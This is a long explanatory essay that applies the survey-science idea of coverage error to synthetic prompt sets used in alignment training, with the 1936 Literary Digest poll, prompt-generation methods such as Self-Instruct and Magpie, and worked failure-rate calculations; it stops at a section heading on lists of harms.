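# Coverage error in synthetic prompt sets used for alignment training

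## What is coverage error, and what is the frame of a synthetic prompt set?

In survey science, coverage error is a mismatch between the people a researcher wants to learn about and the list the researcher picks people from. A pollster who works from a telephone directory cannot reach voters without a listed number, however many calls the pollster makes. A similar mismatch can arise when companies train language models to behave safely, because much of that training uses prompts, or example requests, written by other language models. Some situations that real users bring to a model may be missing from those prompts.

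In an invented but ordinary case, a woman in Cebu has spent forty messages, in a mixture of Cebuano and English, getting help with her father's insurance claim from a chatbot that can fill in forms. In the forty-first message she asks what goes in box 12 and adds that her father has started hiding his heart pills again. A good answer addresses both box 12 and the pills. The developer may have trained the model on thousands of prompts about medication, but suppose that every one is a single message in English with the medical question in plain view. Nobody decided to leave out conversations like hers, but the prompts came from a model that turned a list of topics into questions, and that procedure does not produce conversations in which someone mentions the important thing in passing, forty messages in.

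The prompt set covers this user's topic well but leaves out her situation. A user situation is everything about a conversation that could change the right response: the request, the person, the language, the history, the tools and the setting.

### Why models write the prompts

Alignment training is the stage in which a developer tries to make a language model behave as intended. It follows pretraining, a much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers mostly use two methods, imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, they pair each prompt with a response they consider good, and an algorithm makes that response more probable. In reinforcement learning, they supply only the prompt. The model produces several responses, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader is either a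 person or another model that has learned from people's judgments or follows written rules. Both methods correct the model's responses to the training prompts. How it responds to other prompts depends on how well it generalises.

People can write these prompts, but they are slow and expensive. A language model can turn a few seed prompts, topics, rules or personas into many more prompts, a step called prompt expansion. Privacy is another reason to generate prompts, because production traffic (the conversations real users have with a deployed model) contains names, diagnoses and business secrets. A new product has no traffic at all. Rare harms are also a reason, since a request for help with a weapon or a message from someone in acute crisis may appear too seldom in a sample of real conversations to train on, and the developer wants the model ready before the first one arrives. These are sensible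 reasons, but they lead to a procedure the developer built choosing which situations the prompts cover, instead of users.

### Frames, and the other ways a survey goes wrong

A survey starts from a target population, the full set of units about which the researcher wants to draw conclusions, such as the registered voters of one city. The researcher then needs a frame, which is a list or device that gives access to those units, and might use the telephone directory. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, attribute coverage error to a frame that does not accurately represent the target population, and they distinguish two forms. Undercoverage means that the frame omits units in the population, such as voters without a listed number. Overcoverage means that the frame includes units from outside the population, such as the numbers of shops or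 of people who never registered to vote. Duplicates also count as overcoverage, because a voter with two listed numbers has twice the chance of being called.

Survey methodologists place coverage error within the total survey error framework, which sets out the ways a survey's result can differ from the truth. *The total survey error framework*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides these into problems of who you talk to (representation) and problems of what you learn from them (measurement). Coverage error falls under representation, together with sampling error and nonresponse error. Sampling error arises because the pollster calls only some of the people in the directory, and a different draw would have given a somewhat different answer. Nonresponse error arises when people the pollster chose don't take part and differ from those who do. Measurement error is the gap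 between the true answer and the recorded one, for instance when a respondent misremembers a vote or adjusts the answer to please the interviewer.

Coverage error comes before all of these. It "exists before the sample is drawn", according to a standard survey textbook quoted in *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), so a pollster who called every number in the phone book and got a truthful answer from each would still have it. These errors are much harder to tell apart in a finished survey than to define. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* notes that researchers have lacked comparable measures across the different sources of error, which left it unclear which source does the most damage.

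### The 1936 Literary Digest poll

The best-known case of supposed coverage error, the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, shows how easily people misjudge such errors. The *Digest*, an American weekly with a good record of predicting presidential elections, mailed postcard ballots to about 10 million people, whose names it took mostly from telephone directories and car registration lists. Nearly 2.4 million cards came back. The final returns, which History Matters reproduces, gave 1,293,669 votes to the Republican, Alf Landon, and 972,897 to President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote was 42.9 percent in the poll and 62.5 percent in the election.

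If those cards had been a simple random sample of voters, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would have been about 0.03 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a miss of 19.6 points.

People usually blame the frame. In the Depression, people with telephones and cars were better off and voted Republican, so the magazine had polled the wrong people. George Gallup, whose rival poll had predicted the winner, promoted this explanation for the rest of his career. The paper behind *balance* (2023), a Python package for correcting skewed samples, still attributes the wrong forecast to a large coverage error.

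Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, checked the story against a May 1937 survey in which Gallup's organisation asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. After weighting the answers to match known totals, Lusinchi found that 53.9 percent of voters with a car, a telephone or both had backed Roosevelt. Among the 764 people who remembered getting a ballot, Roosevelt had 56.6 percent. If everyone on the mailing list had replied, the magazine would have named the right winner, but nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned the ballot, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

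The mailing list differed from the true result by 5.9 points (62.5 − 56.6), which is the error due to whom the magazine mailed. The returned cards differed from the mailing list by another 13.7 points (56.6 − 42.9), which is the error due to nonresponse. On these figures, the frame accounts for about 30 percent of the total error.

An earlier analysis of the same survey, by the political scientist Peverill Squire in 1988, found nearly the opposite split, with 11 points for the list and 7 for nonresponse. Lusinchi rejects that estimate because Squire did not correct for overreporting: 64 percent of the people who recalled getting a ballot said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24 percent. The objection is a good one, but Lusinchi's numbers are less precise than their decimals suggest. Gallup's interviewers filled quotas instead of drawing people at random. The 95 percent confidence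 interval for the mailing list runs from 53.1 to 60.1 percent, so the list could account for anywhere from 2.4 to 9.4 points. Nobody knows how the people who didn't return the ballot voted, so Lusinchi adjusted their answers by the correction that fitted the people who did. Without that adjustment, the split is roughly 2 points for the list and 18 for nonresponse. Nonresponse remains the larger source of error under all of these variations in Lusinchi's estimate. A separate survey of telephone subscribers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, supports this, since Landon's followers there were twice as likely to return the ballot.

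The frame was still flawed. Voters with a car or a telephone gave Roosevelt about 7 points less than the electorate did. A poll of them with perfect response would have predicted the right winner, but its coverage error would have been larger than is acceptable in most modern polls. The remedy also depends on the cause of the error. A better mailing list would have recovered perhaps 6 of the 19.6 points, and recovering the rest would have required following up with the people who had thrown the card away.

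### The frame of a prompt set

The survey terms carry over to synthetic prompts with little strain, apart from nonresponse.

| Survey term | In a telephone poll | In a synthetic prompt set |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Registered voters of the city | All user situations in which the developer wants the trained model to behave well |
| Frame | The directory | All situations that the generator, seeds and filters together can produce with a chance above zero |
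| Undercoverage | Voters with no listed number | Real situations that the procedure cannot produce |
| Overcoverage | Shops, non-voters, double listings | Situations no user brings, and the same situation many times over |
| Sample | The numbers the pollster calls | The prompts that came out |
| Sampling error | Luck in which numbers come up | Luck in which prompts the generator happens to write |
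| Nonresponse | People who do not pick up | Situations the developer asked for and the generator sometimes declines to write |
| Measurement error | A false answer | A prompt that misrepresents its intended situation, or a bad model answer or grade attached to it |

People often get the second row, the frame, wrong. In a telephone poll, the frame is a phone book that anyone can open. In prompt generation, the only thing anyone can open is the file of finished prompts, which is a sample but is easily mistaken for the frame. Puts and colleagues revive an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming that shows the difference. A machine makes bolts, and a worker packs them in boxes of a hundred. Someone can count the defective bolts in one box, but no single box is enough to determine how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. A prompt set is like one of these boxes, and its frame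 is a property of the machine. For prompts, the machine consists of the seed topics and personas, the instructions to the generating model, that model's tendencies and sampling settings, and any filters that remove prompts afterwards.

Drawing more prompts fills more boxes from the same machine. Suppose the procedure produces a given situation with probability *q* each time it writes a prompt, and that the draws are independent. The chance that the situation is still missing after *n* prompts is

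(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is one in ten thousand, a set of 10,000 prompts has about a 37 percent chance of missing the situation, and a set of 100,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. This is sampling error, and generating more prompts reduces it. If *q* is zero, the expression equals 1 for every *n*, so a set of any size will miss the situation. For example, if the generator writes only single messages, the woman in Cebu won't appear even in ten million prompts.

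A growing prompt set can even look more complete than it is, because its topic shares settle toward those of the frame. Suppose 4 percent of the prompts the procedure produces concern medication. In a random set of 10,000 prompts, the observed share will typically be within 0.2 percentage points of 4 percent, and in a set of a million, within 0.02. A developer who sees the shares settle may conclude that the set has converged on what users ask, but drawing more prompts from the same frame cannot show whether it has.

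Filters, fixed formats and sampling settings that discard unlikely words give some strings of text a probability of exactly zero. A language model that samples freely gives nearly every string some tiny probability, so its frame could strictly be said to contain everything and have no undercoverage. But if a situation has a probability of one in a trillion, a developer who draws a million prompts has only about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it. In practice, that developer is in the same position as one whose frame lacks the situation, and the remedy for both is to change the process that generates the prompts.

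Survey nonresponse has no exact equivalent in a synthetic prompt set, because there are no respondents to decline. The closest equivalent is a generating model's refusal to write a prompt, such as a message from a suicidal teenager. A situation the model always refuses to write about has no chance of appearing and lies outside the frame. If the model refuses nine times in ten, the situation is inside the frame but scarce, and the one message it writes may well be tamer than the nine it refused would have been. The *Digest* poll gives reason to check which of these has happened before blaming the seed list.

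### Earlier extensions of the framework

Researchers have applied total survey error to several neighbouring fields and had to alter it each time. Sen and colleagues adapted it to digital traces, the posts, likes and page views that people leave on online platforms. These studies have no list of respondents, so the platform serves as the frame, and the mismatch between its users and the target population becomes "platform coverage error". The frame also includes bots and businesses with accounts. The researcher's query then makes a further selection. Collecting searches that contain "Trump" picks up people asking about trump cards and misses people who typed "the president", and if teenagers favour some other word, the query excludes them. Sen and colleagues treat the query as something like a second frame inside the platform. Prompt generation is also layered, from seeds to filters, and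 each layer can only remove situations that the previous one let through.

They also point out that a researcher can usually delete irrelevant material later, but has to repeat the collection to recover what the query missed. Overcoverage and undercoverage in a prompt set differ in the same way. A developer can delete silly or repeated prompts from the finished file, but can't tell from the file which situations are missing.

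*Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, Sen and colleagues, 2023) turns the scheme for online traces into a questionnaire for dataset publishers. The questions cover, among other things, the target population, what the publishers know about the platform's population, and the criteria they used to exclude any data. Most of these questions would suit a prompt set if "platform" were simply replaced with "generator".

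Other work has concentrated on the measurement side. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, compare the labelling of training data to a survey, with the labeller as respondent. On that view a tired labeller who clicks the first acceptable option is doing what bored respondents do, and the order and wording of the items can shift the labels. Their advice concerns who labels and how. The items come as given, and the question of which items ought to exist is a different one. *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) joins the two sides in one formula for census records. Let *I* be 1 if the census captures a person and 0 if not, and let *D* be 1 if it assigns that person to the wrong place. The person's error is then

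*E* = (1 − *I*) + *I* · *D*,

which equals 1 for anyone the census either misses or misplaces. The second term has a clear parallel in synthetic data. A developer's spreadsheet may list 500 prompts from Cebuano speakers, and if all 500 read like an American adult with a Cebuano name, the spreadsheet records a capture where there was none.

The closest analogue to synthetic prompts is simulated survey respondents, language models that answer a questionnaire in the role of a person. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an adaptation of total survey error to these simulations that assigns error to the stages of their design. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured their coverage directly. They compared whole sets of answers, measuring the distance from each human respondent to the nearest simulated one, and then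 compared these distances with those between humans. On two American social surveys, none of the models they tested covered the human respondents as well as other humans did. Under the main settings, every model also did worse than a baseline that drew each answer separately from the human totals and ignored how answers go together. Checks that compare one question at a time missed the failure. The finding is not direct evidence about training prompts, but it is a reason not to infer from plausible separate shares of topics and languages that a prompt set also covers their combinations.

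*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) uses "coverage bias" more loosely, to mean the tendency of pretraining text to reflect English-speaking, educated and affluent people. This is mostly underrepresentation. Rural views, for example, are scarce in the text but not absent, so more data from the same source would include more of them. More data would not fix undercoverage in the strict sense, where the source excludes those views entirely.

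Puts and colleagues made the deepest change by treating the population as a process that generates cases, Deming's machine rather than his box. A survey population is a finite set of people whom a pollster could in principle list, but a trained model has to deal with cases that do not exist yet. One process generates the training data and another generates the cases the model will meet in use, and the model's errors grow as the two diverge. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from the study of uncertainty. They count the way people produced the data, and any change in that process between training and use, as a source of uncertainty in its own right. Other statisticians have objected that the survey terms are hard to translate into machine learning. Puts and colleagues grant this, and also that the separate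 errors are difficult to quantify.

Developers usually split one dataset, train on most of it and test on the remainder. Both parts come from the same frame, so a good score shows what Puts and colleagues call internal validity, meaning that the model has learned the relationships present in that data, but it cannot show that the model works outside that data. If a developer sets aside a tenth of a synthetic prompt set for testing, the test has the same undercoverage as the training. The woman in Cebu appears in neither part, so the score will be the same whether or not the model notices the pills.

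## What should the prompts represent, and how much can a gap matter?

Whether a prompt set leaves anything out depends on what it was supposed to contain. A developer who wants a model to behave well "with users" has not yet defined a target population, because the phrase doesn't specify what to count, which months and products to include, or whether fatal mistakes should get more weight than clumsy ones.

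The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Survey Coverage* (1990), a report on American government surveys, treats a loose definition as a distinct kind of error, called relevance error. This is the squared difference between the statistic the sponsor ideally wants and the one the written specification would yield if carried out perfectly. The committee advises researchers to write down whom they are and aren't studying, and to replace everyday words with measurable ones, such as "persons aged 17 and under" for "children". The specification for a prompt set needs to define "users" in the same way.

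### Four choices that fix the population

Suppose a chatbot has 100 conversations in a week. Ninety are single messages, from 40 people. The other ten come from ten other people and run to 41 messages each, like the conversation of the woman in Cebu. If the developer's frame contains only single-message conversations, the share it misses depends on whether the developer counts conversations, people or messages.

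| Unit | In the week's log | Missing from the frame | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message without its history | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Conversation | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| User | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Cell, each counted once | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Message with its history | 500 | 400 | 80% |

If the frame contains every sentence that people typed, including the one about the father's pills, there is no gap when each prompt is a bare message. A gap appears when prompts also include the conversation history, because 40 of the 41 messages in each long conversation follow something the frame cannot produce. A cell is one category of user situation, such as a combination of topic, language and conversation length. The table uses an assumed 12 cells for the short conversations and 8 for the long ones.

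A message with its history is the unit closest to what training acts on, because the model learns to produce one reply at a time from everything before it. But that unit gives a few very long conversations most of the weight. The calculations below use whole conversations as a reasonable compromise.

The gap also depends on which period's traffic the developer uses for comparison. If the form-filling feature arrived in June, the frame has no gap of this kind relative to traffic from January to May, but it does relative to next year's traffic. Accurate past records can also be the wrong standard. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) recounts how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Campaigners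 replied that figures from the era of slavery could not represent the future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures. A chatbot that works badly in Cebuano will probably attract few Cebuano speakers, so a developer who takes its current traffic as the target will conclude that it needs few Cebuano prompts.

The target population also depends on which products the developer's plan covers. If the plan covers only the plain chat app, and form-filling belongs to a separate product, the woman's conversation lies outside the target population and its absence is an exclusion, not a coverage error. Surveys often exclude people openly. The Current Population Survey, which supplies the American unemployment rate, leaves people in institutions out of both its target population and its frame. That hardly affects an unemployment rate, but the same exclusion would make an estimate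 of disability too low. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology lists redefining the target population to equal the frame among the strategies for reducing coverage error. This is honest as long as the claim is narrowed to match. A developer who does it can report that the model behaves well on single messages in English, but has learned nothing about the form-filling product.

Finally, the developer has to decide whether to weight units by frequency or by possible harm. A survey of shops that omits street food carts may miss a fair share of all sellers but almost none of the total sales. Conversations can have the opposite imbalance, with a small share of them accounting for much of the possible harm. Suppose that somebody mentions a medical danger in passing in one conversation in a thousand, and the developer judges a bad answer there to be 200 times as harmful as a bad answer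 elsewhere. A frame without such conversations misses 0.1 percent of the population by frequency and about 17 percent by possible harm. If the developer judges a bad answer there to be only 20 times as harmful, the share missed by possible harm is about 2 percent. Logs don't contain these weights, so the developer has to defend them as a judgment.

### What "representative" can mean

Developers often describe a prompt set as representative without saying which of these choices they made. People have long used the word without specifying what they mean. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) reports that the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected its uses in 1979 and found nine interpretations. One is "general acclaim", in which "representative" is used to praise the data without making a testable claim.

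Schouten and colleagues link three other meanings of "representative" to ways of drawing a sample. Random sampling is meant to achieve the "absence of selective forces", which means that nothing about a unit affects its chance of being selected. A random draw from a chatbot's logs comes close to this, but a generator's output doesn't, because its seeds and instructions are designed to be selective.

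Quota sampling aims for a miniature of the population, with the same proportions. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed an "approximate miniature" in 1895, and some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Chasalow and Levy point out that a perfect miniature is impossible because it would have to match every combination of features as well as each feature alone. Ten features with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations. *Sample representation in the social sciences* defends a more modest version, in which a representative sample is balanced on all relevant features, but this helps only if the developer knows which features are relevant.

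Purposive sampling, in which the researcher picks cases by judgment, corresponds to "typical or ideal cases". The risk is that the researcher leaves out people who don't fit their idea of normal. For *Middletown* (1929), a famous study of American life, Robert and Helen Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, because they wanted a city "as representative as possible". They also chose it for its small Black and foreign-born population, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city, and they left Black residents out of their results. A developer who collects typical questions about medication may exclude the woman in Cebu in much the same way.

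Representativeness can also mean coverage, in the sense that every relevant group is present in usable numbers. Machine learning researchers use both this sense and that of a miniature, which keeps the population's proportions. Chasalow and Levy note that "representation bias" sometimes means that a dataset's proportions are wrong, and sometimes that a group is too small for the model to learn from even though its proportion is right. The remedies conflict, because the first restores the natural proportions and the second departs from them. Some researchers therefore call a dataset "user-representative" when every subgroup of users has an equal share of it. "Representative" can also describe how a subset relates to the dataset it came from, and some algorithms select subsets that are representative in this sense. If a developer uses one to reduce a million synthetic prompts to 50,000, the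 result represents the original million, including their gaps.

A sample can be representative in one respect and not in another, so Schouten and colleagues define the term relative to a chosen variable. For example, survey respondents are representative with respect to age if every age group was equally likely, on average, to respond. Having more respondents does not guarantee that they are representative. In a 1998 Dutch household survey, a second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47.2 to 59.7 percent, but the estimated share of people with a parent born abroad fell from 12.9 to 12.5 percent. The correct figure for the sample was 15.0 percent.

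### Why a safety set may oversample, and what that cannot fix

In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman suggested that "representative" is hard to define for a sample but easier to define for a sampling method. On this view, a sample may be far out of proportion to the population, provided the researcher knows each unit's chance of selection and corrects for it. *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* describes the modern ideal as giving every member of the target population a known, positive probability of selection.

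This is a good reason to fill a safety set with rare and grave cases. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 involves someone in acute danger. A set of 50,000 prompts in natural proportions would contain half such a case on average, with a 61 percent chance of containing none. If the developer draws these conversations at 1,000 times their natural rate, the set will contain about 500. In a test set, the developer can then count each of the 500 as a thousandth of an ordinary case, which keeps the overall failure rate correct, and can also get a usable failure rate for emergencies alone. A training set needs no such correction because it is used to teach the model, not to estimate a failure rate. However, a model trained on too many emergencies may start to see them in ordinary complaints.

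Oversampling makes a small probability larger, but it can't fix an empty cell, where the probability is zero and there is no case to weight. *balance* gives the example of a survey of North America that questions only people in the United States. No amount of background information about them would make the sample represent Canada as well. A developer also can oversample only the dangers it has thought of. More single-message prompts about medication would still leave out the woman in Cebu.

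### How large the error is

Survey methodologists have an exact expression for the damage that undercoverage does to an estimate. Let *w* be the share of the population that the frame lacks, *c* the failure rate in the covered part and *u* the failure rate in the uncovered part. The true rate is

*P* = (1 − *w*) · *c* + *w* · *u*.

A researcher who can see only the covered part reports *c*. The bias is therefore

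*c* − *P* = *w* · (*c* − *u*),

the uncovered share times the difference between the covered and uncovered rates. If either factor is zero, there is no bias.

Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020), in *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, applied this to an American telephone survey of health. They asked what would happen if the survey moved to the web and every internet user answered it. In data from 402,578 people, 15.0 percent had not used the internet in the past month. Fair or poor health was much more common among them (38.2 percent) than among internet users (14.8 percent), so a web survey would underestimate the national figure by 0.15 × 23.4 = 3.5 points. The error for smoking would be only 0.7 points. The estimate for binge drinking would be 1.4 points too high, because offline people drank less.

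A frame thus has a separate coverage bias for each question, as Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025) stress in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*, and that bias can differ between groups. Hsia and colleagues found that a web survey would understate smoking in the United States as a whole but overstate it by 3.7 points among Americans who had not finished high school. A prompt set could likewise be adequate for measuring how often a model gives dangerous chemical instructions but useless for measuring how often it overlooks a person in trouble.

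Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations, and the frame doesn't cover 4 percent of them. The trained model fails in 0.1 percent of the covered conversations and 3 percent of the uncovered ones. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with any others.

The 960,000 covered conversations produce 960 failures and the 40,000 uncovered ones produce 1,200, for a total of 2,160 and a true failure rate of 0.216 percent. A developer who tests the model on prompts from the same frame will measure 0.1 percent. The bias is 0.04 × (0.1 − 3) = −0.116 percentage points, and more than half of all failures occur in the uncovered conversations. With 100,000 test prompts, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.12 percent, so the developer can be very confident in an estimate that is less than half the true rate.

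The 3 percent is the number that a developer in this position does not have. The answer changes a great deal with it:

| Failure rate in uncovered conversations | True overall rate | Share of all failures that are uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.100% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 0.116% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.216% | 56% |
| 10% | 0.496% | 81% |

A gap that leaves 4 percent of conversations uncovered may be trivial or may contain most of the model's failures, and the developer cannot tell which from its size alone. The uncovered conversations account for most failures once their failure rate is more than 24 times that of the covered ones. The better a model does on the situations it was trained for, the lower this threshold is in absolute terms. If the model fails in 0.1 percent of covered conversations, a failure rate above 2.4 percent in the uncovered ones is enough.

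A test limited to prompts inside the frame also overstates progress. If the developer halves the covered failure rate to 0.05 percent, the test shows a 50 percent improvement, but total failures fall by only 22 percent, from 2,160 to 1,680.

Weighting failures by harm can make the gap matter more or less. Suppose an average failure does one unit of harm in a covered conversation and ten in an uncovered one, perhaps because the frame lacks people in crisis. The covered conversations then produce 960 units and the uncovered ones 12,000, or 93 percent of the total. An estimate based on the frame would be one unit per thousand conversations, when the true figure is almost thirteen. If the uncovered failures are mostly trivial, at a tenth of a unit each, they contribute only 120 of 1,080 units, and the developer has more important problems to fix. The gap can matter even when failure rates are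 equal. If the rate were 0.1 percent in all conversations but uncovered failures did ten times the harm, the uncovered 4 percent of conversations would produce 29 percent of the harm.

### Where the survey analogy strains

A survey tries to measure something that already exists. The *Literary Digest*'s mailing list did not affect how the voters it never reached cast their ballots. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics and Survey Production*, distinguish traditional statistics, which estimates the parameters of a population, from supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled examples in order to handle new cases. Alignment training goes further because it changes the behaviour in question, so the uncovered failure rate *u* depends partly on the prompts the developer did use.

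This is a serious objection to treating every gap as harmful. Suppose the model failed in 5 percent of both covered and uncovered conversations before training, and training brought the covered rate down to 0.1 percent. If the improvement carried over completely, the uncovered rate is also 0.1 percent and the gap does no harm. If none of it carried over, the uncovered rate is still 5 percent and the true overall rate is 0.296 percent. The 3 percent in the worked example corresponds to about two-fifths of the improvement carrying over. Training might even raise the uncovered rate, for instance by teaching the model to answer the last question and ignore everything else. Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens, because survey theory can't predict it.

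The objection doesn't change the formula. After training, the model still has a failure rate in the covered conversations and a failure rate in the rest, and the bias of a test that includes only the covered ones is *w* · (*c* − *u*) as before. The objection does show that a training set can leave cells empty without harm if the model generalises to them. A test set still needs prompts in those cells, because testing the model there is the only way to find out whether it has generalised.

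Survey statisticians have had a version of this argument. *Sample representation in the social sciences* describes a "model-based" school, dating back to work by Richard Royall and Jay Herson in 1973, that revived purposive sampling. Its members use a statistical model of the population to draw conclusions about people they did not sample, whereas Neyman's followers rely on random selection. A developer who trusts a language model to generalise beyond its training prompts is making a similar assumption, usually with a much vaguer idea of what would have to be true for it to hold.

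A different objection is that nobody can sample situations, because no list of them exists. Psychologists raised it decades ago. Egon Brunswik argued in 1943 that experimenters who wanted to generalise beyond the laboratory had to apply the logic of sampling to situations as well as people. According to the Brunswik Society (2022), his critics replied that this couldn't be done, or not easily, and some were still saying so in 1998.

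Conversations with a deployed chatbot leave a record, although it may be an imperfect standard of comparison. Everyday life leaves none, so Brunswik's critics had a point there. Survey researchers, however, have worked without complete lists for decades. In area sampling, they divide a map into segments, randomly choose some, list every dwelling in those, and draw households from the lists. In random-digit dialling, a computer generates random telephone numbers, which reaches people no directory lists. Researchers can also combine several incomplete frames or use special designs for rare populations.

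Area sampling has a fairly direct counterpart in traffic. A developer could draw one hour in every hundred, list only the conversations that began in those hours, and then draw one in fifty of them. Each conversation would have a known chance of selection, 1 in 5,000, even though nobody had listed the whole population. A second frame, such as complaints to customer support, could add cases that the first draw is likely to miss. The objection still holds for a product that has not launched, because it has no traffic to draw from.

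None of these methods is complete. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology estimated that the Current Population Survey missed 23 percent of Hispanic males aged 14 and over. It names the listing of people within households as one large source of error, because interviewers found the right house but did not learn about everyone in it. The methods do provide a defined procedure, though, and other researchers can look for its gaps.

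The population also changes over time. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand, who thought the assumption that future cases will resemble the design data "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". They also cite the harder case in which a model's own actions alter its environment. If a chatbot becomes good at insurance forms, more people will use it for them. If it handles Cebuano badly, Cebuano speakers may stop using it, and the measured failure rate will then fall because the people it failed are no longer counted.

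Anyone who runs a repeated survey has to deal with a changing population. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology warns that business surveys may miss new firms more often than old ones, and for the same reason, new uses of a chatbot are probably the most likely to be missing from a prompt set. A gap can shrink without doing less harm. In the case of internet surveys, the people who remain offline may become less and less like everyone else as more people go online. In the chatbot example, if the uncovered share fell from 4 to 2 percent while its failure rate rose from 3 to 6 percent, the uncovered conversations would still produce 1,200 failures. In Europe, however, Gaia and colleagues found that the bias decreased between 2010 and 2019 for most of the variables they studied. They could establish this because their source, the Eurobarometer, interviewed people face to face in those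 years, including those who were offline.

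## How does prompt expansion leave situations out?

How much of the target population a frame misses depends on how the developer makes the prompts. A synthetic prompt typically goes through five stages before a model trains on it. The developer supplies seeds, topics or rules, and a language model generates prompts from them. A model then rewrites the prompts, filters discard some of them, and a final check discards those that still lack an acceptable response. The probability *q* that one attempt puts a given situation into the finished set is therefore a product:

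*q* = *s* · *g* · *r* · *f* · *a*.

The chance *q* that a situation reaches the final prompt set is the product *s* × *g* × *r* × *f* × *a*, where *s* is the chance that the starting material leads to the situation, and *g*, *r*, *f* and *a* are the chances that it then gets through generation, rewriting, filtering and the response check. If each factor is one half, *q* is about 3 percent, even though no single stage looks severe. If any factor is zero, *q* stays at zero however much the other four improve.

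### Seeds and rewritten seeds

Many pipelines descend from Self-Instruct, a method for expanding a small set of instructions into a large one. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and gave them as examples to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which wrote new instructions. The model then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction, and the researchers added whatever passed their filters to the pool. They ended with 52,445 instructions, averaging 16 words each.

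The frame consists of tasks that GPT-3 could generate from the ideas of one university lab. Each task is an instruction with an answer, so a conversation with forty earlier messages has *s* = 0. Wang and colleagues also excluded instructions with words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", because language models at the time usually could not handle them. Many models now can, but anyone who reuses the set also leaves those instructions out.

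To keep its pool of prompts varied, Self-Instruct rejected any new instruction that scored 0.7 or more against an existing one on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much wording two texts share in the same order. Suppose the pool already contains "What do I put in box 12 of this form?" A new prompt that asks the same question and adds "Dad is hiding his pills again" scores 0.77 against it on the usual version of the measure, so the filter rejects it. The six added words change what a good answer is, but the score stays above the cutoff. The plain question is also much more likely to be generated first, so it is usually the one kept.

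*WizardLM* (2023) uses Evol-Instruct, a method that makes existing prompts harder. It started with 52,000 prompts that another team had generated from 175 seeds, and four rounds of rewriting produced 250,000. Each round applied one of six operations, picked at random, to each prompt. Five of these make the prompt harder, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning steps, and most of the five may add only 10 to 20 words. The sixth asks for a new and rarer prompt.

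That last operation is meant to produce unusual cases, but its instructions require the new prompt to stay in the same domain as the old one and to have a similar length and difficulty. It is also only one choice in six, so about 48 percent of prompts would go through four rounds without it. Neither kind of rewriting can turn a one-line question about a form into the forty-first message of a conversation.

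*REFINE-AF* (2025), which combines Self-Instruct with reinforcement learning, still starts from the same 175 tasks. Other pipelines start from real messages, but their frames can still be narrow. For post-training, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) takes 183,000 prompts from two collections of safety prompts and 300,000 from WildChat, a public set of about one million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, collected with users' consent. From WildChat it keeps only non-toxic first messages in English. The language and first-message rules would each exclude the message from the woman in Cebu, and the toxicity rule may also exclude messages from people who swear because they are frightened.

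### Letting the model play the user

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) needs no seeds. A chat model receives its input in a fixed format, with markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. *Magpie* gave Llama-3-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, only the part that comes before a user's message, and the model continued the text with a message of the kind that usually follows. *Magpie* then fed this message back to the model to get a response, and repeated the process to obtain 4 million message-response pairs.

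Magpie's sampling frame is the range of user prompts the model has learned to predict. Xu and colleagues suggest that models retain an implicit memory of the instructions in their earlier training. If so, Magpie partly reproduces another developer's prompt set, along with its gaps. In one of their two main datasets, over half of the prompts were requests for information. In both, a safety classifier flagged less than 1 percent of the data as potentially harmful, so a plain sample contains little material for safety training.

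Magpie offers a two-dimensional map of meaning as evidence of breadth, on which its prompts cover the areas of three earlier synthetic sets. A comparison with other synthetic sets can't show whether the prompts cover what users ask. Additional instructions can make the model write in Chinese or continue for several turns, although the smaller model sometimes stopped writing as the user. The developer still has to think of each addition, so a language such as Cebuano can be left out.

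### Lists of harms

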